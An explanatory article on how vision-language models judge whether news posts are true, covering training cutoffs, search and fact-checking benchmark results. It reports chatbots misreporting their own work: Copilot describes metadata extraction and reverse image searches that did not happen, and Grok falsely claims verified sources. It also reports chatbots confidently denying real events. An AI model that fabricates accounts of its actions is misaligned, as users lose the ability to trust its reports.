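# Why vision-language models misjudge specialised and recent news: knowledge gaps, training cutoffs and overconfident verdicts

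## What does a vision-language model do when asked whether a news post is true?

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call it a multimodal large language model. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists image input for every current model in its *Models overview*. People now show these chatbots the news. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, described users of the social network X tagging Grok to ask whether a picture is real.

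*XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,400 posts from X, represents each post as a pair *P* = (*I*, *T*), where *I* is one or more images and *T* is the text. The model has to decide whether *P* is real or fake.

In an invented post, a photograph shows people wading through brown water between parked cars. The caption reads, "Tarnbeck this morning, 14 November 2026, after the dam above the town gave way." Tarnbeck does not exist, but we will assume for now that it does.

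### From a picture to an answer

The model first turns the photograph into numbers. A component called the visual encoder cuts it into small squares, 16 by 16 pixels in a common design, and converts each square into a vector (a list of numbers). A photograph 1,024 pixels on a side gives 4,096 squares. Smaller squares preserve finer detail but require more computation. The encoder then relates every square to every other, so the vector for a patch of brown water also carries information about the cars standing in it. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls the resulting vectors visual tokens. A connector then maps these tokens into the space in which the language model represents words (*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026).

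From there on, picture, caption and question form one sequence, and the language model continues it. It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Vo gives the probability of a whole text *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, given the visual tokens **v**, as a product:

*p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | **v**) = *p*(*t*₁ | **v**) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁, **v**) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁, **v**)

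Each token depends on the picture and on all the text before it. The model produces the verdict "false" the same way it would produce a description of the water. No factor in the product represents whether a dam broke, so that fact can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training or what someone puts in the input.

### What training leaves behind, and where it stops

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can then recall without looking anything up. Developers gather training data up to some date before releasing the model, and answering questions after release does not update the parameters. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing.

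Every model is therefore somewhat out of date on the day it is released. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. It also lists an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff is 16 months earlier, in February 2025.

A model's knowledge also doesn't end at a single date. Anthropic considers Haiku 4.5's knowledge "most extensive and reliable" through February 2025, although its training data runs to July 2025 (*How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*). In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) probed text-only models and found that the effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one and varies with the source of the data. *LLMLagBench* (2025), also text only, locates a model's cutoff by asking about dated events. Grok-4 answered well on events from early 2021 through late 2024, but on later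 events its answers got worse and its refusals rose sharply.

### Three ways a post can mislead

A post may carry a generated or altered image. The Tarnbeck picture, for example, might show a flooded street that never existed, made by an image generator from a typed description. The image may instead be out of context, meaning a genuine picture presented as showing a different event, place or time. The Tarnbeck photograph could be one that Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Or the text may be false even though the picture is genuine and in context, for example if heavy rain flooded Tarnbeck that morning but the dam held.

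These faults can overlap, and Xiao and colleagues allow a fake post more than one label. They also keep the labels independent, so labelling an image out-of-context doesn't settle whether the text is true. A post about a real dam failure in Tarnbeck that used the Valencia photograph would pair a true story with the wrong picture, so "Is this post true?" would have no good one-word answer.

Other schemes divide the question differently. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds intent to manipulate, which it treats separately from factual accuracy. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 25,000 professionally fact-checked claims, checks whether the media are authentic, whether the post puts them in the right context, whether the text is true, and whether it omits something crucial. The last check catches posts that are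 accurate in every word but still mislead. The overall score is the worst of the results for context, truth and omission. Leaving out authenticity seems right, since a generated picture openly offered as an illustration deceives nobody. Generated media are common, though, and by the last quarter of 2025 they appeared in more than 25% of the claims.

### Four routes to a verdict

The model may recall the event. This can work for the Valencia flood, because newspapers covered it at length before the cutoffs of both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Recall can also supply background, such as whether any dam stands above Tarnbeck. But a model trained up to June has seen no reports from the morning of 14 November 2026, so recall cannot help it distinguish a real flood that morning from an invented one. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of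 its models, therefore has Claude neither confirm nor deny claims from after May 2026 that it cannot check by searching. The instruction is needed because the model can still generate a verdict, token by token, when it has no knowledge of the event.

Recall also makes tests less reliable. If a test claim is older than the model's cutoff, the fact-checkers' conclusion may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Rothermel and colleagues found that models make more errors on claims that postdate their cutoff, and they add new test claims every quarter to limit contamination.

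When a model doesn't remember an event, it can still judge whether the story is plausible. It might consider that floods are common and dams seldom fail, or notice that a caption has tomorrow's date. This can expose an impossibility or a contradiction, but it cannot settle whether a particular event happened, because people who invent stories try to make them plausible and implausible events do happen. Xiao and colleagues gave models 240 posts, half of them real, without any outside evidence. The posts came from a collection that begins in January 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 90.8% of the fake posts right but only 50.8% of the real ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, getting 65% of the fake posts and 78.3% of the real ones right. The two models, both now old, had nearly the same overall accuracy (70.8% and 71.7%) despite their opposite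 leanings, which suggests that their verdicts depended heavily on a general tendency to call posts real or fake and rather little on the posts.

A model can also look for clues in the picture itself. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photographs, including Saiz's. According to CJR, Perplexity noticed a Spanish number plate, southern European stonework and the muddy water typical of that flood. It used these clues to search for the photograph's origin and found the right place, day and photographer. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt printed with "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

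For the Tarnbeck post, a row of Spanish number plates would be a strong reason for doubt if Tarnbeck were in Denmark. But the scene seldom shows when a photo was taken, since brown water in October 2024 looks much like brown water in November 2026. Inspecting an image also can't confirm that it came from a camera. Flaws such as a shop sign in no known alphabet may reveal that an image was generated, but their absence proves little. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report on a protest picture that was made with Google's Gemini and that Gemini then identified as genuine.

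Retrieval means searching external sources and giving the model the results as evidence. It is the only one of the four routes that brings in information from after the cutoff, and what it can establish depends on whether the search uses the caption or the picture. Searching with the caption tests the story. A report in Tarnbeck's local paper would confirm the flood and perhaps the dam, but not that the photograph shows them. Xiao and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4o's errors to strong support for the text, which led the model to accept posts whose pictures came from other events. Searching with the picture finds pages where it has appeared before. A copy from October 2024 would prove that the photograph does not show Tarnbeck in 2026, whether or not the flood happened. Finding no earlier copy establishes much less, because the picture may be new, generated or missing from the search index.

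Chatbots often check a photograph by describing it in words and searching with the description, as most did in the Tow Center's test. This is weaker than conventional reverse image search, which compares the photograph's colours, shapes and textures with those of stored images, because one description may fit many photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine; both had a partially collapsed ceiling. A chatbot may also have a search tool and not use it, as CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) complains.

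A model may use all four routes in a single answer, and the wording doesn't reliably show how much each contributed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that the reasoning a model states may not be what determined its answer.

### What the verdict labels mean

A common set of verdicts is true, false and not enough information. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of text-only claims, uses "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", plus a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. These labels describe how a claim relates to the available evidence. A claim can be true or false even when the evidence cannot settle it, a distinction central to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). In *AVeriTeC*, if the evidence supports one part of a claim but leaves another open, the whole claim counts as lacking evidence. A hurried reader would call the Tarnbeck story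 confirmed if reports confirmed the flood without mentioning the dam, but under this rule the verdict would be "not enough information".

Showing that a claim is false takes evidence that contradicts it, such as a dated photograph of the dam intact on 15 November, and not just a search that found no confirmation. Human fact-checkers also confuse the two. *AVeriTeC* notes that many agencies mark a claim refuted when no supporting evidence exists, and it told its annotators to relabel such cases. *LLMpedia* (2026), a text-only study of what models can recall, had to give the model that checked its claims a strict rule that "refuted" requires an explicit statement in the evidence that contradicts the claim. Without the rule, a model judge marks claims as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention them. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated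 because it reasoned that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real, although the scene had appeared in the press.

GPT-5's argument from a lack of reports can be reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely a search would be to find reports if the story were true. Suppose that, before any search, the Tarnbeck flood is as likely as not. If a search would find reports of a real flood 95 times in 100, and never of an invented one, then finding nothing lowers the probability of a flood from 50% to about 5%. If the search would find a real flood only 20 times in 100, because the town is small or the water rose an hour ago, the probability falls only to about 44%. A rule against drawing any conclusion from a lack of reports therefore discards some information, but it is sensible for a model that has no good estimate of how thorough its search was. GPT-5's search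 was far less thorough than its argument required.

Systems handle the middle ground badly. In the second AVeriTeC shared task, a public competition, no system scored above 0.1 out of a possible 1 on the not-enough-evidence and conflicting-evidence classes, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

### Abstention, calibration and macro-F1

Abstention means declining to give a true or false verdict because the evidence is too weak. Whether it improves a system's score depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Rothermel and colleagues rate each verdict on a scale from −1 to +1, with 0 for not enough information, and the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. When the right answer is −1 or +1, abstaining gets a penalty of 1 and choosing the opposite extreme gets a penalty of 4. On such claims, a system that always answers −1 or +1 and is wrong a quarter of the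 time therefore does no better than one that always abstains.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred verdicts it marks "80% sure" will be correct. Verbalised confidence is a figure or phrase like this that the model writes as part of its answer, which it generates token by token, as it does the verdict. A model that is right only 60% of the time is still calibrated if it states 60% confidence, because users can then expect it to be wrong that often.

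Macro-F1 gives a low score to a system that always picks the most common verdict. This matters because fact-checkers mostly examine falsehoods, and only about 0.3% of the reviews that Rothermel and colleagues gathered yielded a claim that proved true. On a test with 90 false posts, 5 true ones and 5 that nobody can settle, a program that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time. The F1 score for each verdict class combines the share of that class's posts that the system found with how often it was right when it named the class. The program scores about 0.95 for "false" and 0 for each of the other two classes. Macro-F1 averages the three scores with equal weight, which gives the program 0.32.

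## What do the confident mistakes look like?

Journalists or fact-checkers found most of the published mistakes of this kind, and they rarely report on correct answers. The collected examples therefore show what kinds of mistakes models make, but not how often they make them.

Over five months, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake pictures then circulating online, once before it published its own fact-check and once after. It found 39 major errors. It used the companies' programming interfaces, so the chatbot apps may behave somewhat differently. It also picked claims that were already fooling people, so the models probably do better on everyday news than these results suggest.

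### Real events called fake

A Chinese short video described a man's fall at a building site, where a steel rod pierced him from the armpit to the back of the head, and his dramatic rescue. The accident was real, but the checking system in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) called the video fake.

Luo and colleagues' system uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in two roles, as a content checker and an evidence checker. Both get a few frames from the video, the on-screen text, the title and description, and a transcript. The content checker looks for contradictions between words and pictures, signs of editing, factual errors and manipulative language, but cannot search the web. The evidence checker writes search queries, reads up to five DuckDuckGo results for each, and may search again before it answers. Each checker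 gives a probability that the video is fake. A small neural network, which they trained on labelled videos, combines the two probabilities with its own analysis of the material.

The content checker called the injury "highly improbable". Its instructions were not to reject a video for implausibility alone if it found no technical anomalies, but it gave other reasons too. The video showed text instead of footage of the accident and mentioned a "second episode", which the checker treated as a sign of fabrication. These observations fit a real accident that nobody filmed about as well as they fit an invented story.

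The evidence checker searched for phrases such as "Rebar Through the Brain Rescue", with no town, hospital or date. It found no matching report, did not try again, and answered that the video might be exaggerated or false. Luo and colleagues point out that the region may have had little English-language reporting, that local outlets may have used different words, and that their limit on publication dates may have excluded relevant pages.

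A knowledge cutoff is a poor explanation here. The video comes from FakeSV, a collection released early in 2023, so the accident happened before GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023. It was old enough to be in the training data, but probably too minor to appear there much.

The same evidence checker examined a TikTok video in which an asteroid strikes the Moon. It found no credible report and correctly labelled the video fake. The whole world would have reported a real impact, so finding no report was strong evidence against one. But the checker gave an empty search the same weight when checking an accident on one building site, where it is only weak evidence.

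Another failure has even less to do with missing news. A TikTok video showed President Joe Biden struggling with a teleprompter and seeming confused about where he was at a border briefing, and dated the scenes to 29 February 2024. The collection labels the video real. The content checker answered "fake" and called the date "nonexistent" because February 2024 had only 28 days, although 2024 was a leap year. GPT-4o could not have recalled the events, which came after its cutoff, but identifying a leap year requires no recent news. The evidence checker did not repeat the calendar mistake, but it also answered "fake" after finding earlier gaffes by Biden and none for that day.

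Two wrong answers in the same direction are hard for the system to undo. It turns each checker's probability *p* that the video is fake into log-odds and averages them:

ℓ = ½ ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) + ½ ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

It then multiplies ℓ by a learned weight, which starts at 1, and adds the result to the network's own score for "fake". If one checker gives 90% and the other 10%, their contributions cancel. If both give 90%, ℓ is ln 9, or about 2.2, and at a weight of 1 this multiplies the odds of "fake" by nine. The network then needs strong contrary evidence to overrule the checkers.

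Luo and colleagues also published counts for their whole test, so here we can calculate rates. The table shows how many real videos the checkers called fake in FakeSV and in FakeTT, the English-language collection that contains the Biden video.

| Which checker answered "fake" | FakeSV (238 real videos) | FakeTT (200 real videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Content checker, no search | 14 (6%) | 72 (36%) |
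| Evidence checker, with search | 95 (40%) | 101 (51%) |
| Both | 10 (4%) | 54 (27%) |

The checker that could search labelled real videos fake more often than the one that could not. In FakeTT, both checkers answered "fake" for 107 videos, but 54 of those were real, so their shared verdict was right only about half the time. The trained network correctly labelled 41 of those 54 as real.

Searching still helped overall. The evidence checker caught 85 of the 99 fake videos in FakeTT, while the content checker caught only 54. Without the evidence checker, the system's accuracy on that collection fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. These figures describe one model from 2024 on two collections of short videos, and a newer model might search better. Still, they suggest that the result for the building-site accident was not unusual.

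Models reject genuine photographs as well. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, every chatbot called at least one of the ten press photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. CJR reports that a chatbot sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. Both versions showed the same scene, so the difference must have come from the image file or from chance variation between answers. All ten photographs were authentic, however, so a chatbot that called every image real would have got a perfect score.

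In a more recent case, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an early-2026 model, called footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The footage was real but had a false caption. A user who believed the model would have rejected the caption, but would also have concluded that there had been no fire. The model's training cutoff can't explain the error, since the fire was years old.

### Real pictures moved to another place or year

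On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When X users asked Grok where the picture came from, it said the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. The answer spread, and people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of disinformation.

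*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) recounts that Grok, when challenged, replied, "I base my answers on verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake, but the next day it again placed the photograph in Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made the same mistake, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. The photograph was four days old when the report was published, so neither model can have learned about it in training. Grok can search the web, but AFP does not state whether it did so for these answers.

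Grok made similar mistakes with other photographs from Gaza that summer. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Grok placed another of al-Qattaa's pictures in Yemen in 2016, and gave the same place and year for photographs that Jehad Alshrafi had taken for the Associated Press in July 2025. The German broadcaster DW checked a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza, which Grok had assigned to Iraq in 2014. The Iraq answer may be connected to pictures of Yazidi refugees that a Reuters photographer took in 2014. One shows a girl of similar age and features, but none matches the picture from Gaza, according to AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*.

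In all these answers the wrong date is earlier than the right one. This could happen because the model links a new photograph to the most similar picture it learned about in training. It could also reflect how such cases come to light, since accusing someone of passing off an old photograph as new starts the kind of dispute that fact-checkers investigate. The errors are therefore consistent with a training cutoff but do not prove that it caused them.

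A better test is the Tow Center's photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican, taken in May 2025, the month he became pope. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican but mistook Leo for one of his predecessors, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, which led them to the wrong date and photographer. The pope had changed since their training, while the place had not. But even training data that ran to June 2025 would have contained far more pictures of Francis than of Leo. CJR suggests that this imbalance may explain the mistake but says it cannot be sure.

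A model's strong memory of one event may lead it to misidentify another, even when neither is recent. When Full Fact asked about a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn, England, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a viral recording of the December 2020 Handforth Parish Council meeting. Grok called it a UK city council meeting.

In other cases the model seems to repeat a false location from the post. In March 2026 somebody on X shared footage of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. Grok told users that the footage showed firefighters at a building in Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Grok also insisted that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-generated. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called the footage old.

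Grok accepted a false caption about Glasgow, though it had rejected a true one about Gaza the summer before. Telling a model to trust captions less would help with posts like the Glasgow one but do harm with posts like the Gaza one. Judging either post correctly required knowing where the picture came from.

Models can also date footage too late. ChatGPT and three Gemini models, including 3.1 Pro, identified footage of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 as the march of that name in May 2026. They may have accepted the date that came with the claim, since memory of older pictures would not produce that error.

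A model's account of what it did cannot settle such questions, because a detailed description of a search does not prove that the search took place. Shown a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had extracted the camera's metadata, run reverse image searches on three services and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot contained no camera metadata.

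In the Tow Center's test, only 14 of 280 answers gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully right. This is a strict standard, since someone checking whether a picture shows Gaza or Yemen doesn't need the photographer's name. An answer's tone was little help in judging whether it was correct, because chatbots hedged some correct answers with words like "likely" and stated some wrong ones without hedging. Their longer research modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

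### Invented pictures accepted as proof

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave models the claim that a lobsterman in Maine had caught an extremely rare purple lobster, together with a manipulated picture of the animal. The models could not search. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "true". Its stated reasons were that the picture showed a purple lobster, that the model had "read multiple stories about purple lobsters being caught", and that their rarity supported the claim.

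The picture was what needed checking, so it could not count as evidence of its own authenticity. Stories about other lobsters show at most that such a catch is possible. The rarer the animal, the more closely one should check the picture, so Gemini was wrong to count the lobster's strangeness in favour of a false story. GPT-4o had made the opposite mistake with the building-site accident, counting its strangeness against a true story.

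Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "false" for the same picture. Its explanation was that natural purple lobsters are less vividly and evenly coloured, and that a normal lobster was visible on the right for comparison. This shows that a model could reach the right verdict without a search or knowledge of recent news. It is weaker evidence that Claude is good at detecting manipulation, because a model that labelled every odd-looking lobster fake would also have been right.

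The wording of the task may have contributed to these mistakes. Yang and colleagues allowed the answer "unknown" only if no evidence was available to verify or refute the claim, so a model that wrongly treats the picture as such evidence has no grounds for answering "unknown".

Newer models still accept fabricated pictures. In Full Fact's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all judged an AI-generated image of the Earth, supposedly from NASA's Artemis II mission, to be real. ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also accepted a fake picture of a lunar crater with the Earth behind it. Spacecraft send back pictures of the Earth, so background knowledge makes these forgeries more believable.

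Full Fact's list includes other fabrications that chatbots accepted as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok was also wrong about AI-generated videos of a small boat crossing the English Channel and of the British politician Keir Starmer answering criticism of the government.

### Recent events denied

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before nine that morning, US Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the capture, using text only. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. According to the account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen".

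ChatGPT then suggested reasons why the user might be confused, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", as Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture and attributed claims about it to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Gemini got the news right.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data could not have covered the raid. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. CJR concludes that the error arose because ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

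Claude and Gemini answered correctly on the first morning, which they could hardly have done without fresh information, so reports of the raid were already available. This weakens the objection that the web held much more about it by 5 January. Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, gave Wired a more specific explanation, that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources. Outsiders cannot inspect that process to check the company's account.

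CJR is right that the cutoff alone does not explain the answer, though its argument concerns only the missing search. The cutoff and the missing search together explain why ChatGPT could not confirm the capture, but not why it denied the capture when it could have answered that it had no information about January 2026. Perplexity's answer correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", which should have prompted some caution about the following January.

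Grok made a similar error in Full Fact's test when it stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although he had taken office at the start of 2026. Checking any current news source would have corrected the error, which did not involve image analysis. A model that reads a picture perfectly may therefore still reject a true post if the text reports something newer than the model's knowledge.

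### Mistakes that survive a published correction

Grok's denial about Mamdani came after Full Fact published its fact-check of a claim about him. Five earlier errors also recurred after publication. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the fake Artemis II image real. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the footage from the Emirates AI-generated and gave the wrong year for the "Unite the Kingdom" march. Grok still treated the human chain in Iran and an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

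A model that answers from memory can be expected to repeat its errors, even after a correction has been published or a user has objected. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, made this point to AFP about Grok, which returned to its Yemen answer after a user objected because its training data had not changed. Repeated errors are harder to excuse in a system that can search, because a page answering almost the same question was by then online. Readers can't tell from the wrong answer whether the system didn't search, missed the page, or found it and gave it too little weight.

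Full Fact lists far fewer errors after publication than before. The fact-checks may have helped, or the models' answers may vary from day to day. Asking once before publication and once after is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A later Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, shows that such variation does occur. The charity's staff put the same 22 text-only questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly failed to answer the same question consistently.

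## How much worse are verdicts on news that is newer than the training data?

Measuring how much a knowledge cutoff worsens verdicts takes more than a list of mistakes. It takes many dated claims from before and after the cutoff that are otherwise alike, and these are hard to find because the news itself changes from year to year. VeriTaS, the test built from 25,000 fact-checked claims, comes close. All eight models that Rothermel and colleagues followed over time on it made larger errors on claims from after their cutoffs. Three text-only studies seem to contradict this, mostly because of how they sampled and counted.

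### How VeriTaS scores a verdict

Rothermel and colleagues published VeriTaS at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It has 25 quarterly sets of 1,000 claims each, from the first quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2026. The team has promised a new set every quarter until at least the end of 2028. The claims are in 54 languages, with 39% in English, and come with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos.

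Fact-checkers use different labels, such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios". To make them comparable, four language models read each fact-checking article and turn its conclusion into a score from −1 to +1. VeriTaS uses the average and leaves out claims whose four scores differ by more than 1. When people scored 204 of the claims, they agreed with the models on the class (positive, negative or not enough information) in 97.5% of cases. Errors in the reference scores are therefore small compared with the errors reported below.

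Half the claims in each quarter are sound, meaning they pass the checks for context, truth and omission, and the other half are faulty, meaning they fail at least one. Fact-checkers publish few sound claims, so most of the sound ones began as faulty claims, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini models rewrote until they were correct, keeping the pictures. If a fact-checker had traced the Tarnbeck photograph to Spain, for example, the rewritten claim might be that it shows Valencia on 30 October 2024.

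The error on a claim is the squared distance between the verdict and the right score. A complete reversal gives an error of (−1 − 1)² = 4, and an "unknown" (a score of 0) on a clear case gives an error of 1. The mean squared error is the average over all claims. A program that always answers 0 gets about 1, and one that picks +1 or −1 by coin toss gets about 2. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable limit for acceptable fact-checking, which allows one complete reversal in 40 verdicts if the other 39 are perfect.

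Because errors are squared, a model scores better on average by giving a less extreme answer when the verdict is uncertain. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being sound. Answering +1 has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Answering +0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 if the claim is sound and 2.56 if it is faulty, so its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 2.56 = 0.64, the lowest possible. In general, if the chance is *p*, the best answer is 2*p* − 1, with an expected squared error of 4*p*(1 − *p*).

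### The rise after the cutoff

Rothermel and colleagues drew 100 claims from each quarter and had each model judge them using only what it had learned in training. They report that average error rises from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 after the training cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rises from about 0.3 to over 0.7. An error above 0.8 is not much better than answering "unknown" every time.

The figure of 0.6 cannot be the average over all claims from before the cutoffs, because the eight models average only 0.49 over the whole sample, which includes later claims. It may instead be the level the models had reached shortly before their cutoffs. Their errors would then have begun to grow before the cutoffs, which would make sense if the training data has little coverage of the last months before a cutoff.

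The table compares this long sample with the full set of 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026. Those claims are newer than every model's training data, since the latest cutoff is the end of August 2025, for GPT-5.2. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then the share of claims the model classified correctly.

| Model | 2020 to early 2026, no search | First quarter of 2026, no search | First quarter of 2026, with search |
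|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 (76.0%) | 0.453 (62.2%) | 0.183 (89.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 (89.7%) | 0.632 (81.4%) | 0.275 (90.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 (90.3%) | 0.636 (81.1%) | 0.388 (82.9%) |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.525 (82.2%) | 0.675 (77.2%) | 0.360 (87.2%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 (56.3%) | 0.701 (42.0%) | 0.353 (77.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 (64.0%) | 0.826 (45.3%) | 0.841 (59.6%) |
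| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.600 (74.4%) | 0.887 (69.8%) | 0.318 (86.7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.735 (58.1%) | 0.943 (44.2%) | 0.863 (50.2%) |

Without search, every model did worse on the newest quarter than on the long sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error doubled, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose by 25%. The long sample includes some claims from after the cutoffs, so the comparison probably understates the change.

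The evidence suggests that verdicts on the newest claims are not worse just because those claims are harder. More of them come with videos, which most models handle poorly, but Rothermel and colleagues found the same rise when they looked at text-only claims separately. They measured absolute error, in which a reversal counts as 2 and an "unknown" as 1, so the size of that rise is not comparable with the figures above. Each model also got worse after its own cutoff, even though GPT-4o's came in October 2023, almost two years before GPT-5.2's. A general change in the claims would not explain that pattern.

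The charts cannot show how abrupt the change is, because they average over 200 claims at a time, or half a year of the sample, which would make a sudden change look gradual. The models also answered each claim only once, and five extra reversals in a quarter's 100 claims would raise that quarter's error by 0.2. The rise across all eight models is therefore better evidence than any single model's curve. Part of the rise may reflect contamination, if models did well on old claims because the fact-checks were in their training data.

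### Fewer right answers but less error

Without search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 81.4% of the claims from the newest quarter, and Claude Opus 4.6 62.2%. But Claude had a lower squared error, 0.453 compared with Gemini's 0.632.

Gemini's wrong answers were mostly at the wrong end of the scale, while Claude's were mostly near the middle. Dividing each model's error by its share of wrong answers gives an average error per wrong answer of about 3.4 for Gemini, close to the 4 for a complete reversal, and about 1.2 for Claude, close to the 1 for an "unknown". Both averages are slightly too high, because a verdict in the right class can also be a little off.

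Claude gets no credit for this in the accuracy figure. Any score between −1/3 and +1/3 counts as "not enough information", which is the right answer for only 94 of the 25,000 claims, so a hedged score is almost always marked wrong. GPT-5.2 hedged even more. It put only 42.0% of the claims in the right class, about half of Gemini 3 Flash's share, but its error of 0.701 was not much higher.

Which model is better depends on how much worse a reversal is than an "unknown". Gemini 3 Flash has the lower absolute error, 0.409 against Claude's 0.471, when a reversal counts as twice as bad, but Claude has the lower squared error, which counts a reversal as four times as bad. Squared error seems to reflect the harm more closely for someone who will share a post if the chatbot confirms it, since an "unknown" leaves that person no worse informed.

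### Sound claims suffer most

The models' errors were very uneven. The next table splits the mean squared error on the newest quarter between sound and faulty claims.

| Model | Sound, no search | Faulty, no search | Sound, with search | Faulty, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
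| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.059 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | 1.418 | 0.247 | 1.362 | 0.333 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 1.404 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.270 | 0.635 | 1.032 | 0.707 |

Without search, seven of the eight models had an error above 1 on sound claims, which is worse than if they had answered "unknown" to every one.

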